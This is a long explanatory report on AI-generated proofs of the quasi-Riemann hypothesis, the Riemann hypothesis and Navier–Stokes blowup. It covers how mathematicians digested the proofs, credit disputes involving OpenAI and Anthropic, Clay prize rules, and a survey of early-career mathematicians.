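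So μ(c) times one Gauss sum is the mirror image of another, apart from the two easy factors, and the troublesome sign is gone. This helps because Gauss sums have a symmetry that the signs lack on their own. Tomio Kubota and Samuel Patterson showed decades ago that certain series made from Gauss sums satisfy a functional equation, which lets mathematicians replace a long sum with a shorter one.

Ji uses this to estimate one large sum in two ways. The sum combines many Möbius totals, and in each of them Ji multiplies μ(c) by the label of a different number u. When u is a fourth power, its labels are 1 and the total is essentially the ordinary one. The argument then has three steps:

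1. Bound the whole sum. A standard technique, Poisson summation, rewrites the sum over u as a sum over frequencies, much as one can describe a sound by its pitches. Gauss sums appear and absorb the signs. The functional equation and a second use of Poisson summation then show that the whole sum is small.
2. Bound the part where u is not a fourth power. Each such u has its own L-function, whose zeros control the size of its total. An existing theorem limits how many of these functions can have zeros far to the right, so this part is small too.
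3. Subtract. What remains comes from the fourth powers, and it is a known multiple of a smoothed version of the ordinary Möbius total. That total must therefore be small.

Dividing the bound from step 1 by the known multiple gives about X to the power 0.9983. Step 2 and the errors in step 3 each contribute about X to the power 599/600, which is nearly the same. So ζ has no zeros with real part above 599/600. When X is a million, X to the power 599/600 is only about 2% smaller than X. OpenAI's 7/8 is far stronger, but any fixed power below 1 is enough. Ji accepted a weaker result in exchange for a shorter proof, partly by treating a single zeta function instead of a whole family.

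OpenAI's model followed a similar plan, with sixth powers and a number system built on √−3. Xie (2026) writes in *What the Machine Invented*, a survey of the methods in the October release, that the signs in this version combine with Gauss sums to produce cubic Gauss sums. The symmetry of the cubic sums turns a sparse family of sixth-power labels into a family of square labels. Mathematicians already knew that the terms for that family cancel, on average, about as well as random signs would.

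### What number theorists did with it

Mathematicians had long expected that such a proof would need new concepts. Quanta Magazine reported that this one needed none, and Alexander Dunn called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". He and Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University had developed some of its techniques for another problem, a bias in cubic Gauss sums that Ernst Kummer noticed in 1846. Their solution assumed the generalized Riemann hypothesis, and the techniques later helped to prove a weaker form of that hypothesis.

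The unpacking went quickly, probably mainly because the people who knew the tools best were available and interested, and had a text to read. They had a choice of texts because, according to Xie, people had edited the weaker 11/12 manuscript. Dunn vouched for that manuscript in Georgia Tech's article of 23 October, saying he believed it was correct but that he and others were still trying to understand "what makes the model's arguments work and how far its method can go". By then they could identify the ideas and follow the steps, but they did not yet fully know why the combination works.

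On 19 October Terence Tao posted a sketch of a proof of a neighboring result, that Siegel zeros do not exist. The next day Tao (2026), in *An experimental AI-math challenge*, invited readers to explore such arguments with AI in a way meant to improve human understanding instead of replacing it. His test case was the tenth discriminant problem. Factorization into primes is unique in the Gaussian integers and in eight similar number systems. In 1934 mathematicians proved that there could be at most one more, but they were not convinced until the 1960s that there was none. A tenth system would have forced some L-function to have a zero much like a Siegel zero. Because the answer is already known, the problem is a good place to see what each argument can do.

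Radziwiłł told Quanta that "the vast majority of consequences of RH already follow from quasi-RH". Many theorems that assume the Riemann hypothesis need only a power saving, which is an error smaller than the main term by some fixed power of X. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis provides one, and for many purposes it doesn't matter whether the power is 1/2 or 1/8.

Others began using the result at once. Cureton and Thorner used AxiomProver, an AI system, to help extend it to the zeta functions of all number fields, including that of the Gaussian integers. *Averages of Artin characters and their relation to the Davenport–Heilbronn theorem* (2026) then used their theorem in place of an older, weaker one and obtained better error terms. *Zero-free half-planes for Hecke L-functions over number fields and Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) dealt with a wider class of functions.

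Some people tried to lower the boundary from 7/8. By 12 October, *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (Liu, 2026) had done so. By 15 October, *Amplified moments and a refinement of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (Sang, 2026) had too, but the boundaries in its argument all stay above 0.87, so the improvement is less than 0.005.

People can also use a theorem without understanding its proof. *A conditional bound Λ≤0.13963 for the de Bruijn–Newman constant* (2026) concerns a number that measures how far the zeta function is from satisfying the Riemann hypothesis. The best earlier upper bound was 0.2. The new bound assumes OpenAI's 7/8 theorem, and the paper states that its author had examined neither the proof nor the Lean code. The November proof soon superseded this bound, since it implies that the constant is exactly 0.

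The extensions are better evidence of understanding. Letovsky's comparison with computer programs suggests that someone who understands a proof should be able to adapt it, and extensions of the quasi-Riemann proof appeared within two weeks. But AxiomProver generated the proof for all number fields and a GPT model wrote Ji's first draft, so it is hard to say how much of the adapting people did.

The rest of the October release got much less attention. *Primes between 8th powers?* (2026) calls most of the 722 manuscripts "unreadable" and predicts that journals would reject them without review. Huiberts (2026), in *This is normal bad work*, argues that whoever proves a theorem must at least explain which steps are new and which are well known, and that OpenAI left this work to others. Xie's survey covers only 38 of the 372 problems, chosen for their prominence. Experts dropped other work for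 the quasi-Riemann hypothesis because the problem is famous. A similar proof about a less famous problem could easily go unread for years.

### Reading the November proof

In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), written on the day Alpöge released his proof, Tao ranked that proof and two other new results by how well people had digested them. The best digested was a proof that an ideal fluid without friction can develop a singularity in finite time, which had a readable paper as well as Lean code. Next came the same result for fluids with friction and no outside force. That paper was only technically readable, but its strategy was clear: compute a solution that nearly repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales, then prove that an exact solution lies close by. The proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis came last.

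Alpöge was an author of all three, and all three relied heavily on AI. They differed mostly in how much of the writing up a person had done. After a first look, Tao thought the Riemann proof used the full power of modern work on arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, a vast set of conjectures and theorems that connect number theory with highly symmetric functions. He expected mathematicians to need some time to digest it, but thought having a human author to talk to would help.

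The human author could explain some parts better than others. In his announcement, Alpöge gives one idea that a reader can follow without the rest. It comes from a new proof he had found for the simpler setting of finite number systems, and it starts from an equation of the form

qN = Mᵏ + R

Here M is the sum we want to bound, k is a whole number, q is positive, and R is an error already under control. Suppose we can show that N and Mᵏ have opposite signs. Then they cannot cancel. If Mᵏ is 10 and N is negative, for example, R has to be below −10. So Mᵏ is never larger than R in absolute value, which gives a bound on M even if we don't know how big N is. Alpöge dates this idea to 19 October and says it convinced him that the Riemann hypothesis would be settled.

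The difficulty was finding something similar for ordinary primes. This step uses theta lifts, which belong to mathematics that Alpöge had not yet mastered. Claude compiled his timeline by searching their past work. He warns that where Claude was the expert, he is more or less paraphrasing a machine's summary, which might make no sense. He also suspects that he built odd choices into the argument. So he can explain how the search began, but he relied partly on Claude's account for the last and hardest part.

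The unpublished English version would not have helped much. Its length was corrected from 250,000 pages to about 60,000, but nobody else can check that figure because Alpöge never released the draft. Reading 60,000 pages at 50 a day would take more than three years, and many of them might not be worth reading. For example, Alpöge said that Theorem 1 began by observing that a real number other than 1/2 is either greater or less than 1/2.

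People therefore started with the code. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as a treemap* is an interactive map that shows each of the 175,187 modules as a rectangle. It reports that the code has 17,374,215 lines and that the longest chain of modules in which each depends on the one before has only 203 links, so the proof is very wide but not especially deep. The map also shows how much each module repeats its neighbor and estimates which area of mathematics each module belongs to. These estimates match a language model's classification only about half the time.

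The map locates the steps of Alpöge's timeline using a blueprint by the GitHub user jae-63, who matched the steps to names in the code by searching the code and reading parts of it. The map grades each match from clear to weak and describes the blueprint as "one reader's interpretation". The map is useful for finding where an idea might be in the code, but a reader who finds the right module still has to work out the idea.

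The 76,000-line version of 25 November was a bigger advance, and it came with a reading guide. (McBurnett gives the length as about 300,000 lines, perhaps because he counted a different copy, but the version Rubinstein checked had 76,000.) Within five days, more than 99.5% of the original had turned out to be unnecessary. If the English draft had shrunk in proportion, it would be about 260 pages.

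McBurnett lists several attempts made by 30 November to explain the argument in words. The AI systems Claude, Codex and Gemini wrote a 265-page exposition under Michael Rubinstein's direction, and a 45-page outline of the shortened proof followed. Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University had Claude draft a 73-page account that specifies exactly which steps are still taken on trust. Bartosz Naskręcki built an atlas that links each part of the argument to the Lean code line by line.

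By the end of November, a patient number theorist could explain what the theorem states, how the argument resembles Stepanov's, why a long chain of theta lifts might play the role of multiplicity, and roughly where this happens in the code. For most of the details, anyone would have had to point to Lean or to an AI-written text. McBurnett's list includes no complete account by a person who claims to understand every step. That is a lot of progress for ten days, but well short of what Dunn and his colleagues had in October.

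### What has to happen after a proof

Tao described this situation before either proof existed. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, an essay based on his July lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao (2026) asks what mathematicians want when they solve problems. He starts with the goal of solving as many as possible. That goal rewards wrong proofs, so someone also has to verify them. A verified proof may be incomprehensible, so someone has to explain it clearly. Other mathematicians then have to digest it, accept it and use it in their own work. Finally, the result has to become part of the standard theory that students learn.

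Tao calls this last stage canonicalization. Mathematicians restate the theorem in its natural generality, connect it to related results, and find "its right proof rather than its first proof". He considers this stage the slowest and the most valuable. He points out that AI depends on it too, because the models learned from textbooks and theories that people had rebuilt many times.

Until recently there was little need to list the stages separately, because a person who proved a hard theorem nearly always understood it, could lecture on it and trained students in the new method. Counting solved problems was a reasonable way to measure all of this at once. Tao applies Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being good once people target it. AI companies gain a lot from solving famous problems and much less from explaining them, so the number of solutions can now rise without the understanding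 and teaching that used to accompany them. He predicts a backlog at every stage, which he calls "proof indigestion", and wants mathematicians to give less weight to being first to prove a result and more to explaining, refereeing and rebuilding proofs. Sanderson (2026) similarly proposes in *If math is more than proof* that universities should value a new and compelling "motivated explanation" much as they have valued a new proof.

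The quasi-Riemann proof got through most of these stages unusually fast. Within two weeks, experts had read it and there were new theorems that built on it, and Ji's version in November was a first step towards a simpler proof. The original proof may not get much further, since Alpöge's theorem is stronger for the zeta function and for Dirichlet L-functions. People may still want the method for other number fields, where his theorem doesn't always apply. The November proof passed verification in a day and then slowed down at the next stage.

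Tao's rule of thumb is that authors should not publish a result if they cannot give a clear, expert-level talk on it. He would call a proof that no human can properly explain "incomplete", even after a computer has verified it. Alpöge's proof was incomplete by this standard on 20 November, and Alpöge would probably have agreed, since he wrote that he had only taken a step and intended to write the argument up properly. But if he had kept the code to himself until he could lecture on it, nobody outside Anthropic could have mapped it or written expositions of it in the meantime. Tao's rule makes sense for journals, whose readers expect a finished product, but it would have been a bad reason to hold back the code.

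### Whether AI can do the digestion too

In August, Tao called AI's record on exposition "decidedly mixed". The spelling and formatting are nearly perfect, but the text often spends pages on trivial points and covers the new idea too briefly or obscures it. The opening of Alpöge's unpublished draft fits this description well. So does Dana Moshkovitz's experience in October, when she needed an AI model to help her read another model's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture.

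Tao expects the writing to improve, but he thinks it could also become too smooth. When people write up a proof, they leave traces of difficulty, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, that show readers where to slow down. An AI might remove these traces. As a young man, Tao covered a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain with frustrated notes, and he learned how Bourgain thought by struggling through such papers. His concern seems right, but difficulty helps only if it is in the right place, and Moshkovitz had plenty of difficulty with basic claims.

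Other evidence is more favorable to AI. In the second round of First Proof, an independent test, mathematicians contributed ten research problems whose solutions they knew but had never posted online. Experts judged the AI solutions for exposition as well as correctness. Seven of the ten problems received at least one solution that the referees considered flawless or in need of only minor revision, at a cost of tens to hundreds of dollars each. These proofs were presumably much shorter than the Riemann proof, and the contributors already understood the answers, but the results show that AI can write an acceptable paper at that scale.

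AI can also help people find which methods are worth keeping. Xie had an AI system read the manuscripts for each of the 38 problems and pick out up to three methods that might be useful elsewhere. One was a lemma that OpenAI's model had used to show that three-layer circuits must be very large to perform certain computations. Xie reports extending the result to any fixed number of layers, which is the kind of progress one hopes digesting a proof will lead to. Xie cautions that the survey did not verify the original proofs and that its judgments about what is new are provisional.

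AI may have helped most with refereeing. After Vakil posted Masullo's 940-page manuscript, about ninety people and their coding agents translated it into Lean. McBurnett reports that they found 293 statements that were false as printed. They also showed that the whole argument rests on one step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, so proving that step would be as hard as proving the hypothesis. This second finding explains why the attempt fails, whereas a list of errors would have left open whether Masullo could repair them. It took at most ten days, while Hales's referees had taken four years and were still not certain.

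Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of MIT expect more of this. McBurnett quotes their essay *Mathematics of the Future*, in which they call the best models "already highly effective" at finding errors and gaps in published work. They imagine AI agents distilling a huge library of machine-made mathematics into a form people can read, and mathematicians interpreting it. Etingof has consulted part-time for Anthropic since July, though he says his views are older than that.

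Tao accepts that AI could help journals filter out poor submissions, but he does not believe it can replace human referees. He thinks authors and their tools can encourage acceptance by the community but can't produce it. The disagreement is partly about what digestion means. If it means producing a clear text, AI was already doing much of it in November. If it means that mathematicians come to understand the result and change how they work, better texts can only speed it up, because people still have to read them. A single group spending two weeks on each of the 372 October problems would need about 14 years. Different groups can work at the same time, but many fields have only a few experts, and in some of those fields dozens of problems were solved at once.

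Within ten days of the November proof, the company Axiom had extended the proof's method to the zeta functions of whole families of number fields, assuming that three published theorems are correct. An AI-assisted team had therefore passed the test of adapting the proof to new problems before anyone had published a full human explanation of it. It is safer to conclude that adapting a proof is no longer good evidence that a person understands it than to conclude that the machines understood this one first. This also weakens the case that people understood the October result well.

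The two cases suggest that a proof's length is a poor guide to how long mathematicians will take to digest it, and the familiarity of its ingredients seems to matter more. Dunn and Radziwiłł recognized their own tools in the quasi-Riemann proof. If Tao's first impression is correct, the November proof also uses established theory, and experts in the Langlands program may recognize much of it once somebody shows them the relevant 76,000 lines, or the relevant 45 pages. They would then have a proof they can teach, though perhaps not the right one in Tao's sense.

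Finding the right proof may take new concepts. Alpöge thinks mathematicians still lack the right ones, and McBurnett quotes his view that "any real difficulty is an indication our setup is just dumb at the moment". So far there is little sign of AI supplying them. Xie found many new lemmas and constructions in the 38 groups of manuscripts, but no new theory on the scale of the major ones people built in the 20th and 21st centuries. That isn't strong evidence of a limit on what AI can do, because OpenAI had asked its model to solve problems, not to develop a theory.

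## Credit, prizes and the conduct of AI companies

Just before midnight on 7 September 2026, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted new results about fluid flow, along with a statement about how OpenAI had treated him. He had found the results with Levent Alpöge and a great deal of help from AI. About twelve hours later, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. Both sides had proofs checked in Lean, so they argued over whether OpenAI had taken the idea from Buckmaster and Alpöge, and whether it had solved the problem people cared about.

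### What OpenAI proved

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids. For a fluid of constant density, the main one is

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f

Here u is the velocity at each point, and the left side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid as it moves. The terms on the right are the push from differences in pressure, the friction inside the fluid, and f, an outside force such as gravity or a propeller. The question is whether a flow that starts smooth must stay smooth, or whether the speed can become infinite somewhere in finite time. Mathematicians call the second outcome a singularity, or a blowup. A blowup can't happen in a real fluid, which consists of molecules, so it is a flaw in the equations and has no immediate practical consequences.

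Charles Fefferman of Princeton University wrote the official description of the problem, which can be solved by proving any one of four statements. Under statements A and B, smooth flows stay smooth when no external force acts on the fluid, either in unbounded space (A) or in a space that repeats periodically (B). Under C and D, flows can break down in those two settings, and a smooth external force is allowed. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), its system proved C and D. In the proof, the fluid starts at rest, and the force stirs it into a vortex that spirals inward and stretches long and thin. The vortex speeds up without limit while its energy stays finite.

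This would prove little if f could be anything, because one could write down any flow that blows up, work out the other terms, and define f as whatever makes the two sides equal. But f would normally become infinite too, so the flow's singularity would just come from the one in f. The hard part is to find a flow whose other terms become enormous but cancel so precisely that f stays smooth.

Still, A and C could both be true, because fluids might always stay smooth when left alone but break down if a force pushed them in just the right way. Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* explained that most experts leave the force out of the problem because they assume it makes no difference, so some might say that OpenAI had used a loophole. If so, the loophole was in the official wording, which Fefferman wrote. He said he "was thrilled that the problem was solved",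 according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

This argument mattered for about ten weeks, until Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger result on 20 November, the day Alpöge released the Riemann proof. They had found a singularity that forms with no outside force. Zero counts as a smooth force, so this singularity fits both the official wording and the version that experts had in mind.

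### How OpenAI came to the approach

Buckmaster and Alpöge had worked on the problem for about a year, with slow progress until 15 August. Then they proved that the Euler equations, which leave out friction, can blow up under a smooth force. A week later they had a Lean-verified proof. Buckmaster called the first AI-written version "the most horrendous I have ever read", and they began making it readable. In early September, rumors of their progress reached OpenAI. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI, which apparently already had a team on the problem, only then turned to forcing, the method he and Alpöge were using.

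Buckmaster also described a phone call on 6 September with Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics team, and one of Bubeck's colleagues. According to Scientific American's summary of his allegations, OpenAI offered to let him write up the Navier–Stokes result as sole author, in a paper acknowledging that its model had solved the problem, and Bubeck wanted to exclude Alpöge, who worked for a competitor. When Buckmaster threatened to go to the media, he alleged, the reply was "Why would you ruin your career?" He and Alpöge had been using OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, throughout, and he asked whether OpenAI's model had been given their prompts. Bubeck said no but, according to Buckmaster, would not say whether its training had involved user data.

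OpenAI gives a different account. On 1 September it heard a rumor that two Millennium problems had been solved, and it set a new internal model to work on all the open ones. Separate groups of agents received versions of the Navier–Stokes problem with and without a force. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to find a blowup for the Euler equations with no force, and OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes. The group that solved it had about 10,000 agents working at once and finished on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started. Bubeck put the computing cost at several million dollars. OpenAI says it then contacted Buckmaster and Alpöge, believing that they had also solved Navier–Stokes, and offered a joint announcement that would recognize their priority.

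Both sides agree that OpenAI began its effort because of a false rumor that Buckmaster and Alpöge had a proof for the Navier–Stokes equations. Their proof was for the Euler equations. OpenAI spent millions of dollars trying to match the rumored proof and found one for Navier–Stokes.

Mathematicians disagree about whether OpenAI got the idea of forcing from Buckmaster and Alpöge. At a press briefing, Bubeck said, "We did not use their prompt or proofs to prompt our models". OpenAI plausibly had no need to, since Statements C and D mention a force and the agents could read a stored copy of the internet, which presumably included earlier papers on forcing. But Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reported that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to Buckmaster and Alpöge's, although its Euler proof had used totally different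 means. One would expect this if someone at OpenAI had heard that forcing worked, but also if the agents working on A and B got stuck and those working on C and D did not.

Whether OpenAI's models learned from the pair's work is harder to settle. OpenAI said that its researchers and agents saw none of the work before its release and that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. But it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models, though it considered this unlikely. That possibility should worry anyone who works on a famous problem using tools from a company that wants to solve it first.

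### Who deserves credit for the blowup

Both groups relied heavily on earlier work by two mathematicians in Spain, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. The dominant approach had been to simulate a promising flow on a computer, then prove that a true solution also blows up by accounting for every possible error. In his 2021 dissertation, which Córdoba supervised, Martínez-Zoroa developed a method that needed no computer.

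Their method combines infinitely many well-behaved solutions, called layers, into what Martínez-Zoroa calls an "infinite cascade", which has a singularity. By 2023 they had done this for a version of the Euler equations. Each layer needs only a smooth force, but the forces add up to a rough one, which the prize problem does not allow. The AI-assisted groups found ways to keep the total force smooth.

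Fefferman called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story, and Buckmaster wrote that Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) added a third name, Fan Zheng, and noted that OpenAI's paper cites the earlier work. The society was less worried about credit than about OpenAI's use of a model unavailable outside the company, which it called a major problem for open science. Martínez-Zoroa told Quanta Magazine that it "would have been nice to do this ourselves", but that he was very happy for Buckmaster.

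The November result makes credit harder to assign. As Tao described it, the proof starts from a computed approximate solution. This sounds less like the cascade than like the computer-assisted approach that goes back to work by Thomas Hou and Guo Luo in 2013. If so, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa have a strong claim to credit for the forced blowup, but a weaker one for the unforced version that most experts wanted.

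### The case against the October release

The Association for Human Mathematics condemned OpenAI's October release, writing, "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Aaronson reported that many people mocked this sentence on social media, and he mocked it himself by imagining G. H. Hardy asking Srinivasa Ramanujan, "who asked *you* to prove all these bizarre new identities?" Ramanujan was a clerk in Madras when he mailed Hardy pages of unproved formulas in 1913. Aaronson added that the association's members speak for themselves, not for all mathematicians.

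He is right that nobody has to ask for a theorem. But the comparison with Ramanujan is too generous to OpenAI. Ramanujan wrote to individual mathematicians who were free to ignore him, then spent about five years in England working on his ideas with Hardy. OpenAI posted hundreds of manuscripts and left most of the explaining to others. The association would have done better to complain that OpenAI created a huge amount of work for people who had no say in it.

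Mathematicians had already raised similar concerns in June, in the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics, which the International Mathematical Union endorsed. As The Next Web reported, the declaration objects to companies that train models on published papers without consent, announce results through press releases instead of peer review, undermine attribution and push research towards their commercial interests. It does not oppose using AI in mathematics. The October release skipped peer review, but it included full manuscripts, many with Lean code, so outsiders had much more to examine than a press release.

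Peter Woit of Columbia University was less forgiving about a later announcement. On 26 October OpenAI issued a press release about another Millennium problem, on the Yang–Mills equations of particle physics, claiming to have proved the "Existence of quantum chromodynamics and completions of the Standard Model". Quantum chromodynamics is the theory of the force that holds atomic nuclei together, and the Standard Model covers all the known particles. On his blog, Woit called the episode a "publicity stunt" and contrasted the claim with what the people in charge of the proof had provided.

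When OpenAI released ten results in August, it included a statement on its "responsibility to the mathematical community". Monash Lens' *Generative AI has changed mathematics forever. Where to from here?* reports that the company acknowledged concerns about attribution and who is accountable for the correctness of AI-assisted work. In September, OpenAI said it had published the Navier–Stokes proof to "inform the world about the pace of AI progress" and show what to expect from future models. The title of its October post, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, suggests the same purpose.

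This is a respectable reason to publish, and it helps explain the form of the release. Hundreds of results on one day are excellent evidence of what a model can do. Mathematicians would have learned more from a slower release with better explanations, but that would have been a less impressive demonstration. Aaronson wanted mathematicians to hold the companies to account, but he thought the pace of AI progress and preventing a catastrophe were much more important issues to press than how the companies treat mathematics.

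### Prompts and failed attempts

OpenAI published prompts and what it called "reasoning traces" for only ten of the October results. Leech and colleagues object to the name "reasoning traces" because the documents are compressed summaries of the model's attempts, not a record of its reasoning. For the other 362 problems, readers have the finished manuscripts and OpenAI's general description of how it produced them.

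This affects how much credit the model deserves, but not whether the proofs are correct. OpenAI stated that most of the results came from a single prompt, but a prompt can contain anything from the bare problem to the key idea of the solution. Much can also happen after the first prompt. In the Navier–Stokes work, OpenAI gave its agents the Euler solution, used Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group, and passed these on to the other groups. These ideas all came from AI agents, but someone who saw only the original prompt would know little about how the agents found the proof.

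The failures would be useful too. The model made progress on about 9% of the problems OpenAI gave it, and Leech and colleagues contrast this with a 45% success rate from an earlier announcement. The October problems may have been harder, or OpenAI may have used less computing power on each, but nobody can tell which without knowing how OpenAI chose the problems and what the model tried. A mathematician deciding what to work on would also like to know whether the model had nearly solved a problem or made no headway.

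OpenAI may have commercial reasons to keep its prompts private. That is harder to accept when it is also asking people to judge what its model can do from a single prompt. Ten results would be a reasonable sample if an outsider had picked them at random, but a sample the company picks is much weaker evidence.

### Credit for the Riemann proof

Alpöge gave Claude generous credit in his announcement. In the passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge writes that he "guided us to the right situation", after which Claude "began to leave me in awe". He describes Claude's suggestion about the length of the chain of theta lifts as one of tens of such moments.

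People who give away credit are usually believable, because they lose something by it. Alpöge's case is less clear because he works for Anthropic, which sells Claude and benefits if people think Claude did the hard part. Nothing suggests he is insincere, but a full record of the conversations would be better evidence than his summary.

One way to divide the credit is to ask what would have happened without each contributor. Without Claude, Alpöge would almost certainly not have found this proof in six weeks, because he had not mastered much of the mathematics it uses. It's harder to say what Claude would have done without Alpöge. In August, Anthropic set Claude to work on the hypothesis and got only a partial result, by methods that did not lead to the full proof. This suggests that Alpöge's direction mattered. But he may have used a stronger version of Claude, and by then OpenAI had published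 the argument about Siegel zeros that he built on.

That argument is also an important contribution, and another company's AI model wrote it. It builds on Stepanov's method, and the later steps build on decades of human work on theta lifts. Each of these contributions may have been necessary, so asking what would have happened without them does not show how to divide the credit. The same is true of many human proofs, and mathematicians usually name the people who completed the proof and cite the rest. This convention works less well when the person who completed the proof says that an AI overtook him.

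### Masullo's unfinished manuscript

Alessandro Masullo had planned a year of editing and mathematical review before releasing his 940-page manuscript on the Riemann hypothesis, which reflected 12 years of work, according to EconoTimes' *Stanford Professor Releases Draft Claiming General Riemann Hypothesis Proof* (2026). Instead, Vakil posted it on 20 November, shortly after Alpöge's announcement. Masullo says he did not use AI, according to Il Post's *C'è un altro matematico che potrebbe aver dimostrato l'ipotesi di Riemann* (2026).

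Masullo probably posted the draft quickly to show that his work was independent. If he had waited a year, people might have suspected that he had borrowed from Alpöge's proof or used AI to fill gaps. Posting at once put on record what he had already done.

But it also exposed a draft that was not ready. Readers using AI found problems within hours, and by the end of the month a group had shown that the argument depends on a step equivalent to the hypothesis itself. Masullo learned this in public, in the same week that the hypothesis was proved. During the planned year, he might have learned it from a few reviewers, and would then have had time to look for a way around it.

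Like Masullo, Buckmaster had published sooner than he wanted to. In September, he and Alpöge had wanted to turn their AI-written proofs into readable papers first, but word of their progress had reached OpenAI. He apologized that one of the three papers "can only be described as AI slop". AI had made it much riskier for mathematicians to hold back a result while they finished writing it up.

### The million-dollar prize

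The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December, neither awarded nor refused the prize for the Riemann hypothesis, although some reports that month gave the impression that the institute had refused to pay it. The institute called Alpöge's announcement "a moment of enormous historic significance", but expected that reaching "the required state of rigorous human understanding" would be arduous. It acknowledged that it had written its rules when formal checking was far less developed, but stood by their principles of correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding". Its earlier *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) said that the fluid problem had "apparently been settled" and that the institute's process was "deliberately unhurried".

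The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) does not mention understanding. Under these rules, which date from 2018, a solution has to meet several conditions:

- It must appear in a refereed mathematics publication of worldwide repute. The institute can relax this if experts it has chosen advise that the solution is probably correct.
- At least two years must pass after publication, during which the solution has to survive rigorous examination.
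- Mathematicians around the world must generally accept it. The institute can consider articles, books, conferences and awards as evidence.
- If the institute then decides that the solution merits detailed consideration, a committee of at least three people examines it, and at least two of them must be experts in the area.

Mathematicians had largely accepted the Riemann proof within a day or two, if "accept" means believing that the theorem is true. The December statement suggests that acceptance has to come from understanding, and by that standard they had barely started. Only the institute can decide which meaning applies, because it has sole authority to interpret its rules.

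The institute could not award the prize before November 2028, even if it treated Alpöge's original release as a qualifying publication. If he took a year to write a paper and the referees took another year to review it, the earliest date would be late 2030.

OpenAI does not intend to claim the Navier–Stokes prize, but the rules do not require a claim. The Clay Mathematics Institute accepts no submissions or requests for recognition and monitors the literature itself. Failing to publish the proof in a journal would matter more, because the two-year wait before the institute considers a solution might then never begin.

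If Alpöge and Buckmaster had not found their unforced blowup, the loophole in the Navier–Stokes problem might also have forced the institute to choose between a full prize for a solution that some experts considered a technicality and no prize at all. For most of the Millennium problems, the institute can give a small award for a counterexample if the original problem survives in a modified form, but a resolution of Navier–Stokes or P versus NP in either direction goes through the standard procedure.

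If a solution depends crucially on insights that someone else published earlier, the rules also let the institute name that person in the citation or recommend including them in the award. In September, theHigherGeometer quoted this rule and imagined the Navier–Stokes prize going to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, since the institute "can't give an AI the prize". Grigori Perelman, the only person to have won a Millennium Prize, turned it down in 2010, partly because he thought Richard Hamilton had contributed just as much to the proof of the Poincaré conjecture.

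For the Riemann hypothesis, the institute would have to decide whether the proof depends crucially on an argument by OpenAI's model, and how to treat the part that Claude found. If it cannot decide who deserves the credit, it can award no prize. Alpöge could miss out on the million dollars even if everyone comes to understand his proof. He might never learn why, because the institute does not explain its decisions to the people it evaluates and normally keeps its deliberations secret for 50 years.

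## What mathematicians expect for careers and research

Students who finish a PhD in 2027 have to decide within months whether to apply for academic jobs, and hiring committees have to compare applicants without knowing how much of their work an AI did. Students and committees were already worried about these problems before anyone had proved the Riemann hypothesis.

### A survey of students and postdocs

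Three early-career mathematicians at MIT surveyed people at their own career stage because they thought the public discussion included too many Fields medalists and too few people without secure jobs. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) reports answers from 268 people at nearly 60 institutions. About 85% were graduate students and the rest were postdocs. Most worked in the United States, and most gave pure mathematics as their main area.

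One question was whether the probability of staying in academic mathematics after the PhD or postdoc had gone up or down over the last couple of months. Of the 266 people who answered, 186 (69.9%) said it had gone down.

This number doesn't show how much people's chances changed, because the question recorded only the direction. Someone whose chances had slipped from 90% to 85% gave the same answer as someone whose chances had fallen from 60% to 10%. The question also didn't mention AI, although the previous one did. Lance Fortnow's *Fall Jobs Post 2026*, on the blog Computational Complexity, lists several other reasons for pessimism in theoretical computer science, including hiring freezes, tight funding and American visa policy. But these problems are more than two months old, and respondents knew what the survey was about, so AI probably explains most of the answers.

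The sample is a bigger weakness. Brandenberger and colleagues put the form online on 17 September and asked colleagues at other universities to email it to their departments. It also spread by word of mouth and through conference group chats. Nobody knows how many people saw it and ignored it, and worried people were probably more likely to fill it in. If the true share were only 40%, people whose chances had fallen would have been three and a half times as likely to respond as everyone else. That is a large difference, but not an impossible one for a form that friends forwarded to each other. Brandenberger and colleagues describe the survey as an informal temperature check, not rigorous data collection.

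The survey opened nine days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof and closed on 8 October. Almost everyone answered before OpenAI's release on 6 October, and all answered before the November proof. Neither event seems likely to have made students more confident, but only a repeat of the survey could show how much their views changed.

Of the 181 survey respondents who answered a question about paying for AI subscriptions, 62% paid at least partly out of their own pockets, 23% had access through their department or university, and 20% had access through an advisor or research group. Unequal access to computing power was among the concerns most widely shared by people with otherwise different views of AI. One respondent feared that the job market would become a class struggle between those who could afford the most powerful models and those who couldn't.

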